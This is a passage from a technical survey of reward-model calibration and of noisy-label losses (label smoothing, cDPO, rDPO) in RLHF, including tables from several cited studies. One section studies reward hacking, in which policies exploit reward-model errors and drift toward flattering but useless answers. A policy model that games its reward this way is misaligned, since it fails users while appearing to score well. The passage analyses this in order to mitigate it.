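| HelpSteer2, 1B | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.235 | 0.248 |
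| HelpSteer3, 1B | 0.252 | 0.222 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.267 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 0.270 | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.262 |

Training on vote shares usually gave a better score than training on majority labels, and a much better one on PersonalLLM and most of MultiPref. HelpSteer2 is the main exception. Fang and colleagues also show that the 3B models had smaller reward margins when trained on vote shares, as expected from the loss. They conclude that majority labels tend to harm calibration even where they raise accuracy somewhat.

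Much of the improvement seems to come from making predictions less extreme. The clearest case is the 1B model trained on MultiPref. On RewardBench, the vote-share version picked the right response only 44.7% of the time, worse than guessing, while the majority-label version did so 58.6% of the time. The vote-share version still had the better Brier score, because its wrong predictions were less extreme. Both versions had worse Brier scores than a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair.

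That reference point limits how much vote shares could have added. Dividing a model's rewards by a very large T pushes all of its predictions toward 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, so a well-chosen T should do at least that well. The 1B models trained on PersonalLLM and tested on PPE-P had a cross-entropy of 1.232 with majority labels and 0.759 with vote shares. Temperature scaling would bring the majority-label model to 0.693 or lower, which is better than the vote-share model's reported cross-entropy. The majority-label model was also slightly more accurate, at 58.5% against 57.5%.

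The same argument applies to most of the difference between the 8B models trained on MultiPref. On PPE-P, cross-entropy was 0.911 with majority labels and 0.663 with vote shares. Temperature scaling the majority-label model would close at least 88% of that gap. Since the two models were almost equally accurate (59.9% and 60.4%), a good choice of T might close the rest, but the experiments include no temperature-scaled baseline to test this.

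Some of the improvement comes with better ordering. Using vote shares from HelpSteer3 raised the 1B model's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.8% to 69.1%, which temperature scaling can't do. Vote shares may help the network by indicating which pairs deserve a large margin, information that neither smoothing nor a single constant can supply. The effect isn't consistent, though. On the same test, vote shares from MultiPref raised accuracy for the 8B model but lowered it for the 1B and 3B models.

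The HelpSteer2 result for the 8B model is also hard to explain by shrinking margins alone. On PPE-P, both versions were about 60% accurate, but the one trained on vote shares had a cross-entropy of 0.73, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%, while the one trained on majority labels had 0.67. The model trained on vote shares was apparently the more overconfident of the two.

### How well calibrated current reward models are

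Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They excluded two models trained with a different kind of loss and the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. Each remaining prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They converted a model's four rewards into probabilities of being the best response, pooled the predictions for all positions into ten bins, and computed the ECE. For Bradley–Terry rewards, the probability is e^r for one response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Their printed formula omits the exponential, which is presumably a slip, since rewards can be negative.

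Models with lower calibration error tended to have higher benchmark scores. The correlation was strongest for the categories that test safety and whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in the first two categories, so confidence can follow it more closely, whereas a small slip in a proof makes the whole answer wrong.

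Part of this correlation is arithmetic. On a test where every prompt has one correct answer, an overconfident model gets a lower ECE simply by being right more often. For example, a model might always give one response a probability near 1 and the other three a probability near 0. If it is wrong on a share e of the prompts, the top bin has a gap of e and holds a quarter of the predictions, and the bottom bin has a gap of e/3 and holds the rest, so the ECE is e/2. That is 0.10 at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%, even though the probabilities are equally extreme in both cases.

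The benchmark's answer key also isn't a sample of annotators' votes, so a low error on it doesn't show that a model is calibrated to q, or to how much people's real preferences differ. The study did not compare training losses, so it doesn't show whether smoothing or correction would help.

A different type of model has reported much lower calibration errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. On RewardBench, the results were:

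| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, the baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal model trained with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These numbers measure whether the model places single responses in the right tier (bad, normal or good), not whether it predicts preferences between pairs, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. Accuracy also rose as the ECE fell, and higher accuracy alone would lower the ECE of an overconfident model. The best model also trained on labels for the same three tiers used in the test. The results support using richer labels and a richer output, but the table has no Bradley–Terry model or temperature-scaled baseline, so we can't tell how a conventional reward model would do after rescaling.

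Pan and colleagues found slightly lower squared error with forward correction, which is the closest evidence on loss correction with explicit rewards. Scaling the plain model's rewards by a fitted constant might have produced the same gain, since their plain models tended to look underconfident.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare label smoothing or loss correction with temperature scaling on reward models, though the comparison is routine elsewhere. *SCALE* (2026), which calibrates simple classifiers built on fixed features, uses both temperature scaling and uniform smoothing with a weight of 0.1 as baselines, and repeats every experiment with ten random seeds. It includes uniform smoothing because there is little point in a more elaborate method if the simple one already gives most of the benefit, and this reason applies equally well to reward models.

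The closest test is in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), which used individual items with labels from 100 annotators each, not pairs of responses. It compared hard labels, soft labels based on the annotators' votes, five amounts of label smoothing, and hard labels with temperature scaling, over five random seeds. When measured against majority labels, training on hard labels gave the best ECE, because this measure penalizes a model for being unsure about items on which people disagree. Soft labels did best on all four measures that used the full distribution of the annotators' labels as the target.

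Temperature scaling changed little in that experiment. The fitted constant was about 1.05, so the model was hardly overconfident on the labels used for fitting. The ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.038, and the distance from the annotators' distribution fell from 0.226 to 0.212. Predictions from models trained with label smoothing correlated less with annotator disagreement (0.45 to 0.49) than predictions from models trained on soft labels (0.64), and temperature scaling the smoothed models did not remove the difference. This agrees with the algebra, since neither a fixed α nor a single T contains information about which items are ambiguous.

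A similar experiment on reward models would not be expensive. Researchers could take a dataset with several votes per pair, flip a known share of the labels, and train explicit reward models with the plain, smoothed and corrected losses. They would then fit one scaling constant for each model on held-out pairs. The cross-entropy after scaling, measured against both the flipped labels and the original votes, would show how much each loss improves the predictions beyond changing their scale.

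## How reward scale affects policy training

Much of label smoothing's effect on calibration could come from dividing all rewards by one constant. A modified loss may likewise affect the policy only by rescaling rewards. We can test this by checking whether, for some positive constant c, the modified model gives every response c times the reward the plain model gives it, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. If so, best-of-n selection picks the same responses with either model, and reinforcement learning on either one leads to the same policies once we adjust the penalty β.

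### Where a constant factor has no effect

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the size of its rewards. Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses. β penalizes this same quantity. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It depends only on n, so the policies produced by two reward models with the same n are already at the same distance from the starting model.

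Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, also removes a constant factor from the reward. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 2. As long as the KL penalty stays outside this division, c does not affect the balance between reward and penalty.

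The division also discards information about confidence. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) notes that one response's standardized reward can reach √(N − 1) in a group of N responses, or about 2.65 in a group of eight. This happens when seven responses have the same reward and the eighth has a higher one, whether the gap is 10 or 0.01. If smoothing shrinks such a gap, GRPO's division cancels the reduction.

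### Where it acts like a different penalty

With a KL penalty and no standardization, multiplying rewards by c changes the objective to

c · (average reward) − β · KL = c · [average reward − (β/c) · KL].

The best policy is therefore the same as for the original rewards with a penalty of β/c. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), among others, gives the exact solution, which leads to the same conclusion because it depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β.

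Smoothing with α = 0.1 multiplies small margins by about 0.8, so β = 0.05 acts like 0.0625. The unbiased correction with ε = 0.1 multiplies them by about 1.25, so the same β acts like 0.04. If the methods changed only the reward scale, smoothing would keep the policy closer to the starting model, correction would let it move further away, and adjusting β would undo either effect.

This equivalence holds for the best policy but not for every training step. Training on the scaled rewards with β is the same as training on the original rewards with β/c, except that all gradients are c times as large. Adam, the usual optimizer, removes most of this difference by dividing gradients by a running estimate of their size. PPO is also sensitive to reward scale because it trains a critic, a network that predicts future rewards. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward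 Hacking in RLHF* that very large rewards make the critic's targets vary too much to learn well, which leads to overly aggressive policy updates. Smaller rewards could therefore make PPO more stable even after β has been retuned.

### Why smoothing is more than a rescaling

Smoothing shrinks large margins by a greater factor than small ones. With α = 0.1 and clean labels, the ideal margins are:

| Clean margin | Smoothed margin | Share that remains |
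|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.51 |

No single c fits all three rows, whereas flips shrink IPO's ideal margins by one common factor.

Like the ideal margins under flips, the smoothed margins aren't additive. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The smoothed targets are 1.42 for A over B, 1.42 for B over C, and 2.05 for A over C, but the first two sum to 2.83. A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs a single number per response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so it can't meet all three targets. If the three pairs are equally common, training produces margins of about 1.2 between A and B, 1.2 between B and C, and 2.4 between A and C. If annotators only compare A with C and B with C, the learned rewards are 2.05, 1.42 and 0, which puts B much closer to A than to C. If they only compare A with B and A with C,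 B ends up much closer to C.

To see what this does to a policy, suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, and we train on the rewards 2.05, 1.42 and 0:

| Rewards for A, B and C | β | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: 4, 2, 0 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 3.15 |
| Smoothed: 2.05, 1.42, 0 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 2.61 |
| Smoothed: 2.05, 1.42, 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 3.12 |

Smoothing lowers true reward by 0.54 if β stays the same, but retuning β recovers all but 0.03 of that. Nearly all of the drop in this example therefore comes from reward scale, and a comparison at one fixed β would have attributed it to smoothing even though β is easy to change. Standardizing the rewards wouldn't remove the remaining distortion. GRPO converts the smoothed rewards to 1.04, 0.31 and −1.35, so it now reinforces B, which it would have treated as average under the plain rewards.

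The distortion can be much worse when the comparisons are uneven. In the earlier example with A, B, C and D, where flips made the logistic loss rank B above A, smoothing with α = 0.1 causes the same mistake on clean labels. It puts A 2.18 above D, but it puts B 1.65 above C and C 1.83 above D, so B is 3.49 above D.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on scale, so it can show whether smoothing also changes the order in real reward models. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained explicit reward models with and without smoothing on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, added a newer base model and versions with 25% of the training labels flipped at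 random. Accuracies are in percent:

| Base model and training pairs | Added flips | RewardBench, plain | RewardBench, smoothed | HHH-Alignment, plain | HHH-Alignment, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | None | 64.5 | 61.1 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | None | 68.2 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 25% | 61.1 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 25% | 67.3 | 66.8 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
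| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | None | 75.7 | 76.6 | 84.2 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | None | 77.5 | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 25% | 67.5 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 25% | 76.4 | 78.4 | 81.9 | 83.9 |

Smoothing had no consistent effect on accuracy on unfamiliar data. It raised accuracy on RewardBench in six of the eight settings but lowered it on HHH-Alignment in six of eight. On familiar data, 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, smoothing without added label flips changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, about the size of the sampling error.

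Scores in some categories changed more than the averages did. When Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs, smoothing raised its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 57.9% to 79.7% and lowered it on the safety questions from 74.7% to 67.5%. Rescaling the rewards alone can't change accuracy. But the tables give one figure per setting, and other modifications changed the reasoning score by similar amounts, so some of these changes may come mostly from variation between training runs rather than from smoothing.

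### Scale and step size in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to rescale. Its margin is z = βΔ, where Δ is the log-probability ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one, both measured against the starting model. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), so β changes both the shape of the loss and the size of each training step.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that this second effect can reverse the usual advice about β, which is that a smaller β should let the policy move further from the starting model. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about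 2%, as the formula predicts.

Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below a threshold τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

There is no movement if β is below 2τ, and Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ. The measured peak implies that τ is about 0.0006.

The same rule applies to cDPO, whose gradient has size β[σ(−z) − α] below its target margin. With β = 0.01 and τ = 0.0006, plain DPO stops at Δ = 275 and cDPO with α = 0.1 stops at 166. Plain DPO would also stop at about 166 if β were 0.021. Comparing DPO and cDPO at the same β may therefore mainly measure how far each moves from the starting model and show little about label noise. This calculation is rough, since Kruzhilov leaves noisy labels to future work and Adam partly offsets the effect of β on step size.

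The training loss depends only on the product βΔ, so it doesn't show the difference in distance either. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one that had twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of responses, differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed tenfold in KL divergence. These gaps come from hyperparameters alone and are larger than many of the differences between noise-handling losses.

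### Reward variance and the speed of training

Smaller rewards also slow training down. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which measures how much rewards vary among the responses a policy is likely to write to the same prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so halving every reward multiplies the bound by about 1.6, and multiplying every reward by 0.8 multiplies it by about 1.16. Training could slow down by more than these factors.

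Their experiments tested something more subtle than scale, because they first put all rewards on a common scale. They trained five explicit reward models on different mixes of data, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its order but separated responses less clearly. Pythia-2.8B policies then trained on these rewards and on the true reward itself:

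| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on responses from the starting policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with less separation raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training directly on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the learned models. Across the six reward models (the five trained ones and the version with less separation), the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a perfectly accurate reward built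 to train the policy poorly.

Smoothing does not necessarily slow learning in the same way, because it makes small differences larger relative to big ones. A margin of 1 is 25% as large as a margin of 4, but smoothing with α = 0.1 raises this ratio to 38%. If a policy's responses to a prompt are fairly similar, smoothing followed by rescaling could separate them more clearly than plain training does. Nobody seems to have measured this for smoothed reward models.

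Keeping rewards in a common range doesn't guarantee that they vary enough to train the policy. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models in stages, keeps its rewards between 0 and 1 in every stage so that the KL coefficient needs no retuning. It still needs rewards that differ between responses, because a group of responses with equal rewards provides no signal.

### How smaller rewards delay exploitation

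Policies often learn to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem called reward hacking. The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Shrinking the rewards delays reward hacking for the same reason it slows useful learning.

For example, suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.99% of the time and a flattering but useless answer 0.01% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model gives them 0, 2 and 8. With β = 1, multiplying the learned rewards by c leads to these optimal policies:

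| Factor c | Equivalent β | Good answers | Flattering answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 23% | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 34% | 4% | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 38% | 15% | 0.23 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 28% | 51% | −0.23 |

Reducing the rewards by 20% helps here, but halving them is no better than leaving them unchanged. Researchers who trained only at β = 1 would conclude that a loss with c = 0.8 is robust and one with c = 1.25 is harmful, even though the three reward models contain the same errors.

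Shrinking large rewards more than small ones could help more than rescaling them all equally. Suppose the plain rewards of 2 and 8 reflect how often annotators chose each answer over the ordinary one, because they nearly always preferred flattery. Smoothing with α = 0.1 would reduce these rewards to 1.42 and 2.19. With β = 0.25, the average true reward would then reach 0.93, while no rescaling of the plain rewards gets above 0.30. But smoothing caps deserved and undeserved rewards alike, so it would also limit the reward for an excellent answer. It also limits only the margins of training pairs, so a policy can find responses unlike any in the training data whose rewards may still be extreme.

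Fu and colleagues provide evidence on size from PPO with an explicit reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback and counted how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy's responses to those of the starting model. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the win rate, and so did putting a ceiling on the reward. They then compared ways of transforming the reward. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one epoch, adjusted for length, where 50% would match the starting model:

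| Reward used in PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Reward minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| log σ(reward minus a high reference reward) | 47.6% |
| σ(reward minus reference reward) | 70.8% |

The methods in the second and third rows both rescale rewards linearly at any given moment, but one collapsed and the other did nearly as well as the best method. Over many responses, the gap between the lowest and highest reward is several standard deviations wide, so dividing by it makes rewards several times smaller than dividing by the standard deviation does. If both runs used the same β, this is equivalent to a much stronger penalty. The divisor also grows whenever the policy finds a response with a new highest reward. This suggests that much of the protection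 came from smaller rewards. A run with rewards divided by their standard deviation and a higher β would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

The sigmoid in the last row, which Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward, flattens out at high rewards, so a response far above the reference gains little from a further increase. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives the log-sigmoid version from a similar idea of diminishing returns. Raising a response from 4 below the reference to 2 below it adds 1.89 to the log-sigmoid reward, while raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. Smoothing compresses a large margin equally whether both responses are bad or both are good, so good results for these transformations don't carry over directly to smoothed losses. Fu and colleagues also tested a reward model trained with an extra penalty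 on squared values. It won 0.0% of comparisons, so changing the reward model's loss doesn't automatically give the same protection as changing the reward afterwards.

The sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which already removes most differences in scale.

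Errors in the reward model also do harm in best-of-n selection, and smaller rewards do not reduce that harm. Yang and colleagues scored the selected responses with a stronger reward model. For some plainly trained reward models, these scores leveled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of about 4, which corresponds to roughly 150 responses per prompt.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A study that wants to show that a modified loss does more than change the scale needs these controls:

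- **A separate β for each reward model.** The range should be wide enough to cover the difference in scale. If one model's rewards are half as large, its range of β should reach values half as large too. For DPO, the learning rate needs tuning along with β.
- **Equal KL divergence.** Human judges or an independent reward model should compare policies that are equally far from the starting model. The most informative result is a whole curve of judged quality against KL divergence, because a pure rescaling moves policies along the curve without raising it. Researchers should measure the KL divergence directly, since similar losses can hide large differences.
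- **Rescaled plain rewards.** Multiply the plain model's rewards by a constant so that their standard deviation on the starting model's responses matches that of the modified model, then train with the same β and learning rate. This also keeps the critic's targets at a similar size, which retuning β alone does not.
- **Accuracy on clean pairs.** Some of these pairs should come from the policy being trained. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses ordered 76.2% of pairs correctly on that dataset but 58.7% on the starting policy's own responses, and it was a poor teacher. If accuracy on both kinds of pairs is unchanged, a better policy probably owes its gain to the size or spacing of the rewards, and the rescaled plain model can show which of the two it was.

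## Policy quality in head-to-head tests

Several papers compared policies trained with these losses on the same deliberately flipped labels. Their results differ for rDPO, the unbiased correction. It easily beat plain DPO on film reviews in 2024, matched it on chat data in 2025, and finished a few points ahead in 2026. The results for smoothing are more consistent. It made DPO policies worse in nearly every comparison, but improved a policy trained with PPO on an explicit reward model. All three tests flipped labels uniformly at random, as the correction assumes.

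### Film reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 large continue the first 20 tokens of film reviews, with the aim of making the reviews positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and ranked pairs of generated reviews. The team kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped 40% of the labels. These are the average true rewards of the policies:

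| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 600 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper's standard deviations are close to those of a score that is always 0 or 1, so the average scores are roughly the shares of reviews that were positive. After 1,000 steps, about 12% of DPO's reviews were negative, compared with 17% of cDPO's and almost none of rDPO's.

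This task favours any loss that moves the policy further from the starting model, because the classifier scores only sentiment and a policy's score doesn't fall when its text becomes less fluent or varied. The classifier also decided every clean label, so p is 1 and, with 40% flips, q is 0.6. If cDPO and rDPO both used the true flip rate, the ideal margin is 0.08 for cDPO, 0.41 for DPO and infinite for rDPO. At β = 0.1, cDPO would multiply the odds of the positive review by 2.2 and DPO by 58, while rDPO would increase them without limit. The final rewards of the three policies follow the same order. Plain DPO with a smaller β might therefore have closed much of the gap with rDPO.

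### Why smoothing helped PPO but not DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues also used the flipped pairs to train explicit reward models for 1,000 steps, then trained a policy on each with PPO. The average true reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. With the plain loss and no flips, it was 0.99.

Reward scale alone probably does not explain this result. At a rate of 0.4, smoothing multiplies small margins by about 0.2 and the correction multiplies them by about 5. The plain model's rewards are therefore in the middle, but its policy did worst. A medium scale would normally do best, because small rewards slow learning and large ones make reward hacking more likely.

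A more likely reason is that PPO and DPO use the margin differently. DPO computes the margin from the policy itself, so capping it limits how much the policy can learn from a pair. In PPO, the policy writes new responses and is trained toward those with the highest reward. If the reward model has memorized flipped labels, some new responses may get undeserved extreme rewards, which smoothing can reduce. *GRAM* and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also reported better or steadier PPO training with smoothed reward models.

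Chance could also explain the 0.09 gap between plain and smoothed PPO. The comparison gives only one result per loss, and its standard deviations measure variation between reviews, not between training runs. Single measurements can vary by more than this gap, since the reward of the DPO policy in the table fell by 0.21 between steps 200 and 400 and then recovered by 0.16. Accuracy on clean pairs would show whether smoothing had improved the reward model's ordering, but the PPO comparison reports only the policies' rewards.

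### Chat data, where the correction made no difference

Nishimori and colleagues compared six losses on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained on 20,000 pairs for one epoch, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the policy's response was more helpful than a reference response on 1,024 test prompts. cDPO and rDPO used the true flip rate. For ROPO, the team used only the loss, without its filtering of suspect pairs. The win rates, in percent, are averages over ten sets of generated responses:

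| Loss | Anthropic HH, no added flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Without added flips, cDPO and rDPO use a flip rate of zero and are identical to DPO, so the small differences between the first three rows in those columns are due to chance. With 40% flips, rDPO is still within 0.3 points of DPO on both datasets. At 20% and 30%, it is slightly behind.

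One reason is that DPO lost only about five points on each dataset because of the flips, so even a perfect correction could not have gained much more than that. The film-review test left more room for improvement, since DPO's share of positive reviews fell from 99% to 88%.

Chat responses are also harder to learn from. At a 40% flip rate, the correction needs about 25 times as much data, so the 10,000 film-review labels are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which is plenty for learning that positive reviews beat negative ones. The 20,000 chat labels are equivalent to about 800 clean ones, but the policy has to learn about accuracy, detail, tone and safety from them, across all kinds of requests.

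An implementation error is another possibility. In the appendix, the second term of the rDPO loss appears to have the wrong sign, which would turn the correction into a rescaled version of cDPO. However, the weights in the printed cDPO loss also appear to be swapped. With no flips, that formula would train the policy to prefer the worse response, so the code that produced cDPO's 60.2% win rate must differ from it. The rDPO formula may be a misprint too.

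### One epoch or two

The length of training matters because the three losses start out almost the same. At the first step every margin is zero, so each loss weights all labels equally. At a label-flip rate of 0.2, this weight is 0.50 for DPO, 0.30 for cDPO and 0.83 for rDPO. The gradients differ only by a constant factor, which Adam largely removes. The losses start to behave differently only once the margins have grown.

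Luo and colleagues measured this difference. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and three random seeds. A reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 compared each policy's responses with those of DPO policies trained on unflipped labels for two epochs. Since the opponent is the same in every column, 50% means "as good as DPO with clean labels". cDPO and rDPO again used the true flip rate. RW-DPO is the team's own reliability-weighted method, and PLC-DPO is a competing method that the next subsection explains. The last column gives the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly:

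| Loss | One epoch, mean of 10–30% flips | Two epochs, 10% flips | Two epochs, 20% flips | Two epochs, 30% flips | Two epochs, mean | Accuracy on clean pairs, two epochs, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 65.2 |
| cDPO | 29.3 | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 66.2 |
| rDPO | 30.4 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 64.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 39.2 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 62.4 |
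| RW-DPO | 39.3 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 63.0 |

After one epoch, DPO, cDPO and rDPO were about one point apart. After two, rDPO led DPO by 4.6 points and cDPO trailed DPO by 3.9. Nishimori and colleagues trained for a single epoch, so they may have stopped before the correction could make a difference.

rDPO did not win by ordering pairs better. Its accuracy on clean pairs was slightly below DPO's, and cDPO had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate. Across the five methods, higher win rates went with lower accuracy almost without exception. Chowdhury and colleagues report the opposite, a strong correlation between clean accuracy and average reward. In their film reviews, ordering pairs and writing good responses both depend on sentiment. On UltraFeedback the two skills can come apart.

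The policy's distance from the starting model fits these results better. In the running example, with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, the ideal margins are 0.59 for cDPO, 1.05 for DPO and 2.20 for rDPO. At β = 0.01, the two responses' log-probability ratios must differ by 59, 105 and 220 to reach these margins. DPO with β = 0.0048 would have the same target as rDPO on this pair. More training also moves the policy further, and a second epoch on clean labels raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%, a larger gain than any difference between the three losses. A second epoch also allows more memorization, so distance may not be the whole explanation, but memorized flips should have hurt rDPO most.

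### Gains that don't come from undoing flips

Several methods beat DPO trained on the original labels, which a loss that only undid the added flips could not do. In the chat test on UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss with 40% added flips won 60.7% of comparisons, while DPO trained on the original labels won 60.3%. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat DPO trained on the original labels at every flip rate, and they reached 53.8% and 52.8% without any added flips.

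The sigmoid loss led DPO on UltraFeedback by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points with 40% flips, so more than half of the larger lead was not due to the added noise. The 2.2-point increase has a standard error of about 0.8, counting only the randomness in generating responses. On Anthropic's data the lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points, an increase that could easily be chance. Variation between training runs, which Nishimori and colleagues did not measure, would add to the uncertainty. Their ramp loss won more often with 20% flips (62.1%) than with none (61.2%), so that variation may well be about a point.

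The original labels contain some errors, which a robust loss might be correcting. If DPO's win rate falls in proportion to the shrinkage factor 1 − 2η, which fits its UltraFeedback results fairly well, the original data would need a flip rate of about 17% for a perfect correction to gain 3.0 points. The sigmoid loss corrects imperfectly, since it lost 2.6 points when flips were added. Pan and colleagues' software flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, which would account for 0.8 points. Errors in the original data probably explain some of the lead but not all of it.

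PLC-DPO offers a clearer case, because Luo and colleagues checked which labels it corrects. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort each pair into three states: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie. The method works as follows:

1. It computes the margin z of DPO's implicit reward, subtracts a running average of the margins, and divides by their running standard deviation.
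2. A high standardized margin counts as evidence that the label is right, a low one as evidence that it is reversed, and one near zero as evidence of a tie.
3. These three weights mix the plain loss ℓ(z), the reversed loss ℓ(−z), and a tie loss log(1 + e^|z|), which pulls the margin towards zero.
4. After an initial period of plain DPO, the method blends this mixture with the plain loss, and uses more of it when one state clearly dominates.

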